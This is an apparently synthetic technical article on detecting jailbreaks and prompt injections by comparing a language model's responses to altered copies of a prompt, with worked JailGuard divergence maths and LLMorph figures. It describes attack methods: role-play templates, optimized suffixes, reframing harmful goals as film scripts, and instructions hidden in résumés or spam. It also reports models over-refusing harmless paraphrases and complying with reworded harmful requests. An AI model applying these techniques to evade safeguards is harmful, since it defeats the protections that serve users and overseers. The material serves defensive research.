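# Detecting adversarial prompts to language models with metamorphic relations and smoothing

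## Metamorphic testing, jailbreaks and the detection problem

A large language model writes a response to a piece of text called a prompt. Companies that release these models train them to refuse some requests, and developers who build products on them add their own instructions. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody has written, or found with a search program, to get past that training or those instructions.

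One way to detect adversarial prompts is to make slightly altered copies of each incoming prompt, run the model on them, and compare the responses. A question about train times should get much the same answer after a misspelling or a change of wording, but a prompt that an attacker has tuned to one model, character by character, often stops working when it is altered. Comparing outputs in this way comes from metamorphic testing, a branch of software testing. The related idea of taking a vote among the copies comes from image classification.

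### The oracle problem

To test a program, a tester runs it on some input and compares the output with the right answer. The source of the right answer, which may be a table, a person or a second program, is called an oracle. Often no oracle is available. In *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) define the oracle problem as the situation in which verifying a test result is extremely difficult or impossible. Their example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It is easy to check that the program's answer is a route, but showing that no shorter route exists could require listing all the alternatives, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the network.

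Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way round this in *Metamorphic Testing*, the technical report that introduced the method. If roads run both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a. A tester can therefore run the program in both directions and, if the two lengths differ, conclude that it is faulty without knowing the correct length. In the report's worked example, a program with a mistake in the line that updates distances returns a route of length 34, which would be hard to check in a large network. The reverse run, together with runs over two stretches of the route, exposes the mistake. Chen and his co-authors meant the method for software in live use as well as under development, because nobody normally verifies the many outputs of a working system.

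The textbook example is a program that computes sin x to a hundred digits. A tester who enters x = 1.234 doesn't know what the hundredth digit should be. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can also enter π − 1.234 and compare the outputs. Apart from rounding, they must match, and a mismatch proves a fault, though it doesn't show which output is wrong. Finding such relations takes knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues point out in the 2018 review that this one is easy to find from the definition of sine as a ratio of sides in a triangle, but hard to find from the infinite series that programs use to compute it.

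A metamorphic relation, then, is a rule saying that if several inputs are related in a stated way, their outputs must be related in a stated way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For a program f and two or more inputs,

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Here Rᵢ is the input relation and Rₒ the output relation. In the sine example, Rᵢ is "x₂ = π − x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₂) = f(x₁)". A test fails when Rᵢ holds and Rₒ does not. If Rᵢ does not hold, the test is uninformative, however much the outputs differ. Rᵢ almost always holds with sines, because subtraction is reliable, but very often does not hold with language.

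The outputs need not be equal. Remove one of several alternatives from a database query, for instance, and the new results should be a subset of the old ones. For prompts, an invariance relation requires equivalent outputs, such as the same verdict for two paraphrases, and a difference relation requires the output to change, as when somebody adds a negation. The prompt as received is the source prompt, and a changed copy made from it to test a relation is a variant. (Software testers say "follow-up input".)

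Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. A program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x. Metamorphic relations are necessary properties of a correct program, but even a complete set of them, if it could be written, might not be sufficient to show that a program is correct.

The oracle problem is acute for language models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), attributes this to tasks with several acceptable answers, vague requirements ("helpful", "harmless"), and responses that can vary between runs of the same prompt, sometimes even with random word selection turned off. Metamorphic relations still apply. Cho and his co-authors gave an older version of GPT-4 a premise and a hypothesis and asked whether the hypothesis followed from the premise. The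 model answered "neutral", but when given a paraphrase of the input, it answered that the hypothesis did follow. At least one answer had to be wrong, and detecting this required no human label.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its safety training should have made it refuse. A model will usually refuse a direct request for something dangerous, but *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways in which attackers get round this. Some wrap the request in an elaborate template, typically a story in which the model plays a character without rules. Others use software to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of the request. One such search uses the internal workings of a freely available model, and the strings it finds have also worked against commercial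 models that the attacker cannot inspect. In another method, which needs no inside access, a second language model rewrites the request until some version succeeds.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input to replace the user's or developer's task with the attacker's own. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and attributes the weakness to developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, where current models enforce no security boundary between the two. A job applicant can hide an instruction in a résumé so that an automated screening system recommends hiring the applicant, regardless of what else the résumé says. A fraudster can hide one in a message so that a spam filter lets it through. According to Infosecurity Magazine's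 *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre's experts think developers may never fully remove the vulnerability and should focus on limiting the damage.

The spam case shows why a defender might want to compare responses. A filter that scans responses for harmful content can catch some jailbreaks, but a successful injection may produce only the words "not spam", which contain nothing harmful for the filter to detect. To know that this answer is wrong, the defender would need the correct verdict on the message, and would then have no need for the model. This is the oracle problem again, so it was natural to try the same remedy of comparing responses.

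### From blaming the program to blaming the input

Metamorphic testing has to be adapted to detect adversarial prompts. In testing, the tester chooses the input and treats a broken relation as evidence of a fault in the program. A detector instead takes the model as fixed and checks prompts from unknown users, so a broken relation is evidence that the prompt is adversarial.

In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) state that their aim is to detect adversarial images, not to assess the classifier. They trained a network to recognise ships, aircraft and similar objects, then made adversarial images by adding faint noise calculated to mislead it. Their detector rotates a picture slightly, or shifts, scales or shears it, and runs the network again. A picture labelled as a navy ship, for example,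 should keep that label after a small rotation. If the outputs agree, they trust the image. In one adversarial picture, a rotation of half a degree cut the network's confidence in "submarine" from about 73% to about 13%, and the label changed to "carrier ship". The matching clean picture kept its label with similar confidence.

Their detector reached 96.85% accuracy on images it had not seen before. This is high, but the attack was a one-step method that targeted only the classifier, and its noise was not designed to survive rotation. They had also trained the network on randomly transformed images, which made its predictions more stable on clean images and so made adversarial ones easier to distinguish. Language models are not trained in this way for every kind of rewording.

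Zhang and colleagues brought the approach to prompts with JailGuard, a detector that flags a prompt when the responses to its variants differ too much. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) places it alongside metamorphic tests of safety behaviour. It rests on an empirical premise: attacks are more fragile than ordinary prompts. The premise has to carry a good deal of weight, because a broken relation has three possible causes:

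- The prompt is an attack that stops working when someone changes it.
- The prompt is harmless and the model has made an ordinary error.
- The variant is bad: the mutator, which is the procedure that makes variants, has changed something that matters.

A detector should raise an alarm only for an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fragility of attack prompts to how attackers produce them. An attack prompt comes from a crafted template or a long search, so a minor change can destroy whatever made it effective. This explanation is convincing for a string of characters that a program has tuned to one model, but it applies less obviously to a persuasive story in plain English, which may depend little on its exact words.

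Ordinary errors are common enough to matter. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied models that accept one phrasing of a harmless request and refuse a close paraphrase. They took 2,000 prompts from existing collections, used software to write five variants of each, and ran the models at a setting meant to remove randomness from the responses. The share of prompts refused ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B, and the refusals included prompts with close neighbours that the same model had accepted. The prompts deliberately sound risky, so everyday traffic should produce fewer such contradictions. Some of the apparent inconsistencies may also be due to bad variants, because the test for whether a paraphrase kept the original intent was fairly loose (a similarity score of at least 0.60 on a scale whose maximum is 1).

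A variant is bad when the input relation doesn't hold, for example because a misspelling produces a different word or a paraphrase drops a "not". In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) reports that his group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models with 36 relations, and on average 18% of the tests failed. They examined 937 of the violations by hand and judged about 62% to be true faults of the model. The rest were false positives, where the transformation had changed the meaning, the outputs differed but were both acceptable, or the automatic comparison of the two texts had gone wrong.

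None of those inputs was an attack. A detector that treated every broken relation as an attack would therefore raise an alarm on about one harmless input in six, and for a defender the 62% would be false alarms as much as the other 38%. The comparison is rough because these were language tasks such as judging sentiment, and a model's decision to answer or refuse may well be steadier than its answers. Still, it shows why no practical detector can simply adopt the tester's rule that one violation is enough. A detector must also give its verdict while the user is waiting, whereas a tester has time to investigate and correct mistakes. Terragni notes that a violation in a language model doesn't point to a particular line of code, and someone has to work out where the trouble lies.

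Matching responses do not show that a prompt is harmless either, just as passing the sine test does not show that a program is correct when it always returns 0. If an attack works in every paraphrase, the model complies each time and the detector finds no discrepancy. If every variant breaks the attack, the model refuses them all and the responses also match, so a detector that compares only the variants needs a separate rule for that case. Mekala's team could treat agreement as grounds for trust because they knew which attack they were facing. Zhang and colleagues are more careful and concede that JailGuard may fail on unseen attacks.

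### Taking a vote instead

The second root of the subject is smoothing, which replaces one decision by the majority or average decision over many randomly changed copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version for images that later work builds on. Their method takes any classifier f, adds random Gaussian noise ε to every pixel of an image x, classifies the result, and repeats. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class c for which the probability P(f(x + ε) = c) is highest. Large random noise tends to drown out a small change that an attacker has chosen with care. If the leading class wins by a wide enough margin, one can also prove that no change below a certain size can alter the result, and such a proof is called a certificate. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the same procedure.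 On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images, and for 49% it was provably right under every change of size less than 0.5. (A change of size 1.0 could alter a single pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness.)

Detection and smoothing are easy to confuse because both run the model on changed copies of a prompt. If ten copies produce seven refusals and three compliant answers, a detector treats the split as a warning sign, while smoothing returns the majority decision, a refusal. If seven copies get an answer and three a refusal, the detector still raises an alarm, but the smoothed system answers the request. If all ten get compliant answers, neither method offers any protection. SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, applies this kind of voting to prompts. Unlike with a grid of pixels, however,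 it is far from clear what should count as a small change to a sentence.

That leaves three questions. Which relations hold for harmless prompts, so that a violation is worth acting on? Who can evade the check once they know about it? What, if anything, can anyone prove about untried prompts?

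## Choosing relations that hold for natural-language prompts

A relation is worth using in a detector if it almost always holds for harmless prompts and often breaks for attacks. Misspelling, paraphrase and translation look like promising sources of such relations, but each has exceptions that an ordinary user could run into. A designer has to decide what a change to the prompt must preserve, and which part of the response depends on what is preserved.

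### Comparing verdicts instead of wording

A model rarely explains how to boil an egg in the same words twice, so a detector that compared wording would find differences for nearly every prompt. The verdict, meaning whether the model answers or refuses, varies much less. In an application that sorts messages, the verdict is the label, such as "spam" or "not spam".

Cho and colleagues found that comparing freely worded answers can cause false alarms. For longer answers, they used a small language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, and counted two answers as equivalent if their lists had a similarity score above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because this method failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same thing. When answers were limited to three fixed labels, the comparison caused no false alarms.

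A relation can also hold for a coarse output when it would fail for a finer one. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should get the same label from a program that sorts sentences into positive, neutral and negative. If the program gives a numerical score instead, "excellent" should score higher than "good", so the relation no longer holds.

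This suggests a test for variants that is easier to apply than sameness of meaning. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), a study of reasoning agents, defines a change to a problem as meaning-preserving if the old and new problems have the same correct solutions. Applied to verdicts instead of solutions, this definition makes a variant valid when the right verdict on it is also the right verdict on the source prompt. "How long should I boil a potato?" is not a paraphrase of a question about eggs, but it is a valid variant because a model should answer both.

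Software has to infer the verdict from the response, and it makes mistakes. Anonto and colleagues searched for phrases such as "can't" and "sorry", which is quick but would presumably count "Sorry to hear about your cat" as a refusal. A guard model, which is a second model trained to judge whether text is safe, can be just as sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, report one that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, three classifiers voted on each response. People rechecked 135 responses that the vote had counted as compliance and judged that 94 did not comply.

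The choice of verdict also limits which attacks a detector can catch. If a hidden instruction in a résumé raises the applicant's score from 4 to 9, a detector that checks only for refusals will miss it, because the model answers with or without the instruction. A detector for this application has to use the score as the verdict.

### Changes to characters and words

*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), an early framework for testing language models with metamorphic relations, classifies 13 changes by size and by their effect on meaning. It classes all seven character-level changes, from swapping letters to adding random ones, as meaning-preserving. This is usually right, since "What time does the libary open?" should get the same verdict as the correctly spelled question.

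But a single typo can also produce a different word. Changing one letter in "Where can I buy gum near the school?" turns "gum" into "gun", and a more cautious response to that question is not an error. Heavier noise can make a word unrecognizable. Cho and colleagues found that one of their mutators had turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile.

Even extra spaces can change a model's answer, though here the fault lies with the model. In *LLMORPH*, a later paper on their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) asked GPT-4o a question about glaciers that the supplied passage did not answer. The model correctly replied "unknown", but with some extra spaces in the text, it gave a wrong answer taken from the passage.

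Synonym substitution changes the wording of a prompt while, ideally, preserving its meaning. A model should answer "How do I fix a bicycle tyre?" if it answers the same question with "repair". This relation can fail on harmless prompts. The standard counterexample is "How do I kill a Python process?", where "kill" is the ordinary technical term for stopping a program. A model that reacts to the word may refuse this question but answer it when "stop" replaces "kill". A poor synonym such as "murder" can cause the opposite failure, where the model answers the original question but refuses the altered one.

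Anonto and colleagues deliberately produced such cases by softening or hardening a prompt's key words, one of their four ways of rewriting prompts. Their results suggest that a designer can't carry a relation over from one model to another, even when the two refuse equally often. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. For each refused prompt, the researchers scored how differently the model had processed it from the most similar prompts it had accepted. By this measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were severe contradictions, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

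Some precautions are easy to implement. The mutator in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* replaces a word only with another of the same grammatical type, and leaves names, numbers, pronouns and negations unchanged. This would protect "Python" if the software recognised it as a name, but it would not protect "kill".

Tests for bias substitute one group of people for another. Hyun and colleagues require that a model give identical outputs to users from different demographic groups who submit the same text. A request for baby names should get an answer whether the family is Polish or Kenyan. Age is harder to substitute, because a model may properly help someone choose a whisky for a forty-year-old but decline if the recipient is fourteen.

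### Paraphrase, translation and added text

A paraphrase keeps the request and may change everything else about the sentence. "Can you recommend a book about the Romans?" and "I'd like to read about ancient Rome, where should I start?" should get the same verdict. Bad paraphrases tend to lose a small detail. For example, "What could burglars learn from my holiday photos?" is a sensible worry, but without "my" it starts to sound like a question from a burglar.

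The best evidence that paraphrase separates harmless text from harmful text comes from Pinneri and Louizos, who tested six guard models. They measured how often at least one paraphrase of a text changed a model's rating from safe to unsafe or the reverse. This happened for fewer than 1% of texts that a model had confidently rated safe, and for 36% to 75% of texts confidently rated unsafe. A detector needs a difference like this. However, the study paraphrased models' responses, not users' prompts, and the unsafe groups were probably small, because several of the rates are simple fractions such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

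Their results also show that the kind of paraphrase matters a lot. When they rewrote texts as Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk, the rate for confidently safe text rose from 0.25% to 6.5% in one guard model and from 0.06% to 18.9% in another. A mutator that paraphrases for a detector should therefore use plain language and avoid stylistic flourishes.

Back-translation translates the prompt into another language and back again, which tends to remove odd phrasing. The model still reads its usual language, unlike when it is given the translated prompt itself. A request for a cake recipe should get an answer in any language, and *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such agreement across languages as a metamorphic relation for both safety and quality. This seems like the right standard for models, but they violate it too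 often for most detectors to rely on it. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, measures disagreement on a scale where 0 means the same safety judgement in every language and 2 means an even split among four categories. The most consistent model, Grok 3, scored 0.51, and Mistral 7B scored 1.35. With a model like Mistral 7B, a change of verdict may reflect only how little safety training it received in the second language.

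Another family of relations adds text that has nothing to do with the request. A question about train times should still get an answer if the user adds that the weather has been lovely. Whether an addition is irrelevant depends on the request, though. Adding "My neighbours are away until Sunday" to "How do I open a locked door without the key?" can make a common question sound like a plan for a break-in. A designer can reduce this risk by drawing additions from a short list of bland sentences rather than at random from other people's messages.

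Deleting text is riskier because a prompt is often only two or three sentences long. If the user with the locked door had explained that the house was their own, deleting that sentence would remove the best reason for answering. Hyun and colleagues classify removing sentences as meaning-preserving, which may be reasonable for a long news article whose topic comes up in every paragraph.

### The same goal in a different framing

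Some attacks contain no strange characters or wording for a mutator to disturb, because the attacker keeps the request and changes the story around it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani et al., 2026) splits a prompt into a goal G, the task the user wants done, and a framing F, the way the prompt presents it. In one example, the goal is a guide to cheating in online exams, and the reframed prompt asks for a film script in which a character works through the steps.

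They model the decision as a weighing of considerations. Doing the task brings rewards r and penalties b, the framing determines the weights ω(F) placed on them, and the model complies if

ω(F) · (r − b) > U,

where U is a learned threshold. Take two considerations, helpfulness and harm, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that r − b is (4, −6) and U is 0. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is −1 and the model refuses. A film script that shifts the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the total to 2, and the model complies, although the goal and the harm are what they were before. Farzam and colleagues take this scheme from research on human attitudes, and assume it rather than demonstrate it in language models. It does make clear why a harmful prompt can succeed without any technical trick.

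The corresponding relation is that two prompts with the same goal should get the same verdict. It holds for a pancake recipe, whether the user asks for it directly or asks for a scene in which a grandmother teaches a child to make pancakes. It fails for the locked door, because someone shut out of their own house and someone outside a neighbour's house both want the door opened, and a sensible model may help only one of them.

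Counting the user's purpose as part of the goal would not fix the relation. The film script also changes the stated purpose, to entertainment, so the relation would no longer cover the attacks it was meant for. No definition of "goal" seems to admit every honest explanation and exclude every dishonest one, since the two can be word for word the same.

A mutator based on this relation would remove the framing and restate the request in one plain sentence. Farzam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite seed prompts while keeping either the goal or the framing fixed, and their collection of 6,269 prompts includes bare requests of this sort. If a model answers the framed version and refuses the bare one, the framing made the difference, but it could be either a disguise or a good reason to answer. This relation can therefore justify a closer look at a prompt but is a poor basis for blocking it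 outright.

Farzam and colleagues trained a small network to separate a prompt's goal from its framing in a model's internal activity, instead of comparing verdicts. Their detector flags a prompt if its framing looks unusual compared with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. A more elaborate version classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly, depending on the model. The separation was only partial. In Llama 3 8B, the part of the representation meant to capture framing had an association of 0.22 with the framing and 0.18 with the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that some overlap is unavoidable because not every goal fits every framing. This also makes it difficult to reframe prompts automatically.

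### Relations that expect a change

Difference relations suit tasks such as rating sentiment, where "I enjoyed the film" and "I did not enjoy the film" should get different labels. They rarely work when the verdict is whether to answer or refuse. "Which plants are safe for cats?" and "Which plants are not safe for cats?" have opposite answers, but a model should answer both. Negation changes the right verdict only when it turns a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse, as when a question about keeping a dog away from chocolate becomes one about getting a dog to eat it. The detector could pick out such prompts only if it could already identify harmful ones.

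The whole detection setup can be checked before anyone relies on it by using a few pairs of prompts whose correct verdicts are known to differ. A model that refuses every prompt satisfies every invariance relation, but it will fail on these pairs. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* uses a similar control, with one contrastive relation alongside seven that preserve meaning.

Under the containment relation, a prompt that contains a harmful request is itself harmful, so a model that refuses part of a prompt should refuse the whole prompt. For example, an attacker might add forty meaningless symbols to a forbidden request to make the model comply. If the model refuses the request once the symbols are deleted, the full prompt must have been harmful too. Every part of a harmless prompt should also be harmless, as with "When does the museum open, and is there a café?" Cho and colleagues' catalogue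 includes a similar relation for fake-news detection, in which joining a false report to any other report must give a false report. Erase-and-check, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, depends on containment.

The relation fails for harmless prompts that quote harmful text. A user may paste in a threatening message and ask how to report it, or a moderator may ask whether a post breaks the rules. Both prompts contain text that the model would refuse if it stood alone. Cutting a prompt mid-sentence can also make the relation fail, since "How do I make a bomb shelter?" becomes a harmful request without its last word. Cutting only between sentences prevents this second kind of failure but not the first.

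### The LLMorph experiments

Examples like these show that a relation can fail, but not how often. Cho and colleagues provide the largest body of figures. They reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated relations explicitly, and extracted 191 relations for 24 language tasks, including eleven for content moderation and ten for detecting toxic language. Most of the relations require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires different outputs. They left out papers that dealt only with bias.

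The LLMorph tool applied the 36 chosen relations to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things. Each task had 1,000 items, and the models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2.

Their design included no attacks, and it also altered less of the input than a jailbreak detector would. Each input consisted of an instruction and a text for the model to work on, and the mutators changed only the text. A developer trying to catch prompt injections could do much the same if they know which part of the input came from outside. A jailbreak detector has to alter the user's whole message, including the instructions, and these figures don't measure how stable models are under such changes.

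The average violation rate of 18% conceals a wide spread. These are the rates for some of the relations most relevant to a detector, as Cho and colleagues report them:

| Change to the text | Expected output | Tests in which the relation broke |
|---|---|---|
| None (same text run again) | Same | 10% |
| Capitalisation | Same | 10% |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | Same | 11% |
| Spaces added | Same | 12% |
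| Back-translation | Same | 16% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Keyboard slips | Same | 21% |
| Characters replaced at random | Same | 23% |
| Antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Negation added | Different | 27% |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39% |

The first row may be the most important because it shows that rerunning the same text unchanged still produced mismatched outputs in one test out of ten. A good part of the 18% therefore comes from variation in the model's outputs, or from the comparison method misjudging two acceptable answers. Changing the capitals did not visibly raise the rate above that baseline, and paraphrasing added perhaps seven points, though the subtraction is rough because the mix of tasks varies from relation to relation. For a detector, the rate that matters is the excess over an unchanged rerun.

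Violation rates across all 36 relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest was for a relation that swaps two names and requires the opposite relationship, so that "parent" becomes "child". The researchers list it among their most effective relations, though they suspect that their comparison method misjudged some valid answers in that task, where several answers can be right. One relation that was almost never violated uses three statements, where the first implies the second and the second implies the third. It requires only that the model not label the first and third contradictory, which leaves two of the three possible labels acceptable. A detector using a relation like that would raise almost no false alarms, but it would probably also miss almost all adversarial prompts.

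The 62% of hand-checked violations that were real faults is also an average. The researchers checked three randomly chosen violations for each combination of model, task and relation. According to the paper on the tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A designer would therefore do better to look up the false-alarm rate for the relation in question, or preferably measure it, than to rely on the average.

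Bad variants were the most common cause of the false alarms. Cho and colleagues point out that an instruction to replace a sentence's keywords with unrelated terms does not specify which words are keywords or what counts as unrelated. Exact rules cause fewer false alarms. *LGMT* (2026) derives 20 types of relation from formal logic, and an audit of a sample of its reports suggests that few were false. But its method applies to arguments with premises and a conclusion, and most prompts do not have that form.

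Rerunning tests helps with some errors but not others. The researchers reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of these, 28% failed all ten times, and 62% failed more than half the time. Among false alarms caused by a bad variant, 46% failed every time, as expected, since every run used the same variant. Among those caused by the comparison of outputs, between 0% and 11% failed every time, depending on the type of error. A detector that reruns suspicious prompts will remove much of the random noise but keep most of its bad variants.

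The least encouraging result for a defender is that the relations missed most of the model's errors. The data sets came with correct answers, so the researchers could count these misses. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held although the model's answer to the source text was wrong. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation broke. The relation therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers, because the model tended to make the same mistake on the variant. If attacks behaved like ordinary errors, a detector built on one such relation would miss most of them. A defender has to hope that attacks are more fragile than ordinary errors, but these experiments don't show whether they are.

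### Moderation software and newer models

Testers of moderation software have a simpler task, because they start from text they know to be harmful. Their relation is one-sided, requiring only that harmful content stay flagged after a slight change. *MTTM* (2023) derived eleven relations, at the level of characters, words and sentences, from 2,000 messages by real users. It found error rates of up to 83.9% for Google's moderation software of the time, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) collected 21 methods that users of four platforms had used to get toxic messages past the software, and applied them to text turned into images. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) tested audio moderation with 14 relations, such as changes of pitch, and found error rates of up to 51.1% for Tencent's product and 16.7% for Nextdata's.

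Studying what evaders do is a better way to find relations than listing changes that are easy to program. A detector has to use these relations differently, because the moderation tester disguises plain text that the software catches, while the detector receives text that is already disguised. If an attacker has replaced letters with look-alike symbols, adding more symbols will not help much, but a mutator that turns them back into letters may reveal a request that the model refuses. The moderation tests also used only toxic content, so they don't measure how often harmless messages would change verdict.

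Most of the figures so far come from models that are one or more generations old. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* provides some from 2026. It starts with 97 harmful requests, of which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95%, and applies seven kinds of change, often several in succession, to produce 1,836 variants. Classifiers reported 312 cases where a model refused the original and complied with the variant. After three people checked each case, 19 remained in which the variant kept the harmful intent and the model actually complied.

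That is 19 out of about 3,400 tests, or roughly one in 180, compared with an apparent rate of one in eleven. These two models' verdicts on plain harmful requests are therefore very stable, and nearly all the apparent instability came from the test setup.

The variants had passed automatic checks for grammar, naturalness and, in most cases, similarity of meaning. People judged that 89% of a sample of 150 had kept the harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 variants that appeared to change the verdict had clearly kept it. A variant that has lost its harmful content is much more likely to get an answer, so such variants are overrepresented among those that change the verdict. If the sample of 150 is representative, a variant that had lost the intent was roughly fifteen times as likely to change the verdict as one that had kept it. A designer who relies on the share of acceptable variants in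 a random sample can therefore badly overestimate how many alarms will be genuine.

Swapping one group of people for another produced the most reported changes, 100, but only three were real when checked. Paraphrasing produced 95, of which eight were real. Changing "I" to "a person", or the reverse, produced two in 46 tests, and neither was real.

Even the human judgements are debatable. In the paper's leading example, the source prompt asks for the most offensive slurs that the user can direct at one ethnic group, and Claude refuses. The variant asks what slurs "will be used" against another group, and Claude lists some, with a remark about educational use. The authors count this as a failure of the model. One could also argue that the variant drops the stated intent to insult someone, and that a question about what people may face deserves a different reply. Agreement among the three judges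 was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### A procedure for admitting a relation

These results suggest how a designer could decide whether to use a relation with a particular model and a particular group of users.

1. Collect harmless prompts from the traffic that the detector will handle. Add some that are harmless but look risky, like the one about the Python process, because everyday prompts seldom come near the boundary between answering and refusing.
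2. Run each prompt several times without changing it and record how often the verdict changes. An invariance relation is unlikely to do better than this.
3. Make a variant of each prompt, run it, and count the changes of verdict. The sample needs to be fairly large. A relation with a true violation rate of 1% would still get through 300 prompts without a single violation about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.
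4. Have at least two people read every violation, along with a random sample of the other variants. For each pair they should decide whether the right verdict is the same for both prompts, and whether the software read the model's verdicts correctly.
5. Apply the relation to known attacks as well. If it holds for them too, it is useless, however well it behaved on the harmless prompts.

The hand check is most useful for deciding what to do next. Suppose that synonym substitution changes the verdict on 40 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and that unchanged reruns do so on 12. If 25 of the 40 turn out to be bad variants, the designer can restrict the mutator, for instance by barring it from changing technical terms or words on a list of risky ones, and measure again. If some verdicts were misread, the designer can keep the relation but needs a better classifier. If the variants are good and the model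 does treat "kill" and "stop" differently, improving the mutator will not help, and the designer can either limit the relation to prompts without such words or reject it. The designer has to repeat the measurements whenever the model changes, because the new version may behave differently.

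## Turning broken relations into a detection score

Even a well-chosen relation breaks on some harmless prompts, so a detector has to measure how far the responses disagree before flagging a prompt. JailGuard calculates divergences, which measure how much the responses to the variants differ, and flags the prompt if any divergence is too high. *A Mutation-Based Method for Multi-Modal Jailbreaking Attack Detection* (2023), the first version of the JailGuard paper, has 19 mutators and covers ten types of attack on text and images. The journal version, which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, has 18 mutators and covers 15 attack types, of which eight mutators and 12 attack types are for text alone.

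### From eight responses to one decision

JailGuard makes N variants of the incoming prompt, eight by default, and sends them to the model it protects. It compares the responses with one another and does not use the response to the incoming prompt itself. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as follows:

1. Turn each response into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A standard software library supplies a vector for every word, based on how people use the word, and JailGuard takes the average over all the words in the response.
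2. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of responses, Sᵢⱼ = Vᵢ · Vⱼ / (‖Vᵢ‖ ‖Vⱼ‖). It equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The results form a table with N rows and N columns.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that its entries add up to 1: Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + … + Sᵢₙ). The row now has the form of a probability distribution, provided that none of the similarities is negative.
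4. For every pair of rows, calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another: Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) ln(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)). It is 0 when the rows are identical.
5. Flag the prompt if any Dᵢⱼ reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text. Flag it too if every response contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

The refusal rule in the last step covers attacks that stop working in every variant. It also flags harmless prompts that the model always refuses, but the users who send them would probably not have got an answer anyway.

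A small example shows how the numbers behave. Suppose there are three responses, of which the first two are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The first two rows of the table are (1, 1, 0.5) and the third is (0.5, 0.5, 1). After division by their totals, 2.5 and 2, they become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The divergence of the first row from the third is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.188 + 0.188 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19.

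That is almost ten times the threshold. (The divergence of the third row from the first is slightly larger, 0.22, because the measure isn't symmetric.) If the odd response has a similarity of 0.8 to the others, the same sum gives about 0.0215, which is just enough to raise an alarm. At 0.9 it gives about 0.005 and the prompt passes.

The batch size affects whether JailGuard raises an alarm. If seven of eight responses are identical and the other has a similarity of 0.8 to them, the largest divergence is about 0.012 and JailGuard raises no alarm. If the eight split evenly into two groups with that same similarity between them, the divergence is about 0.025 and JailGuard raises an alarm. A single odd response among eight can also set off the alarm, but only if its similarity to the others is below about 0.75.

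The exact formula seems to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the average squared difference between rows, average accuracy on 1,000 prompts fell from 80.4% to 78.2%. Using a different source of word vectors changed accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy here is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that the detector classifies correctly.

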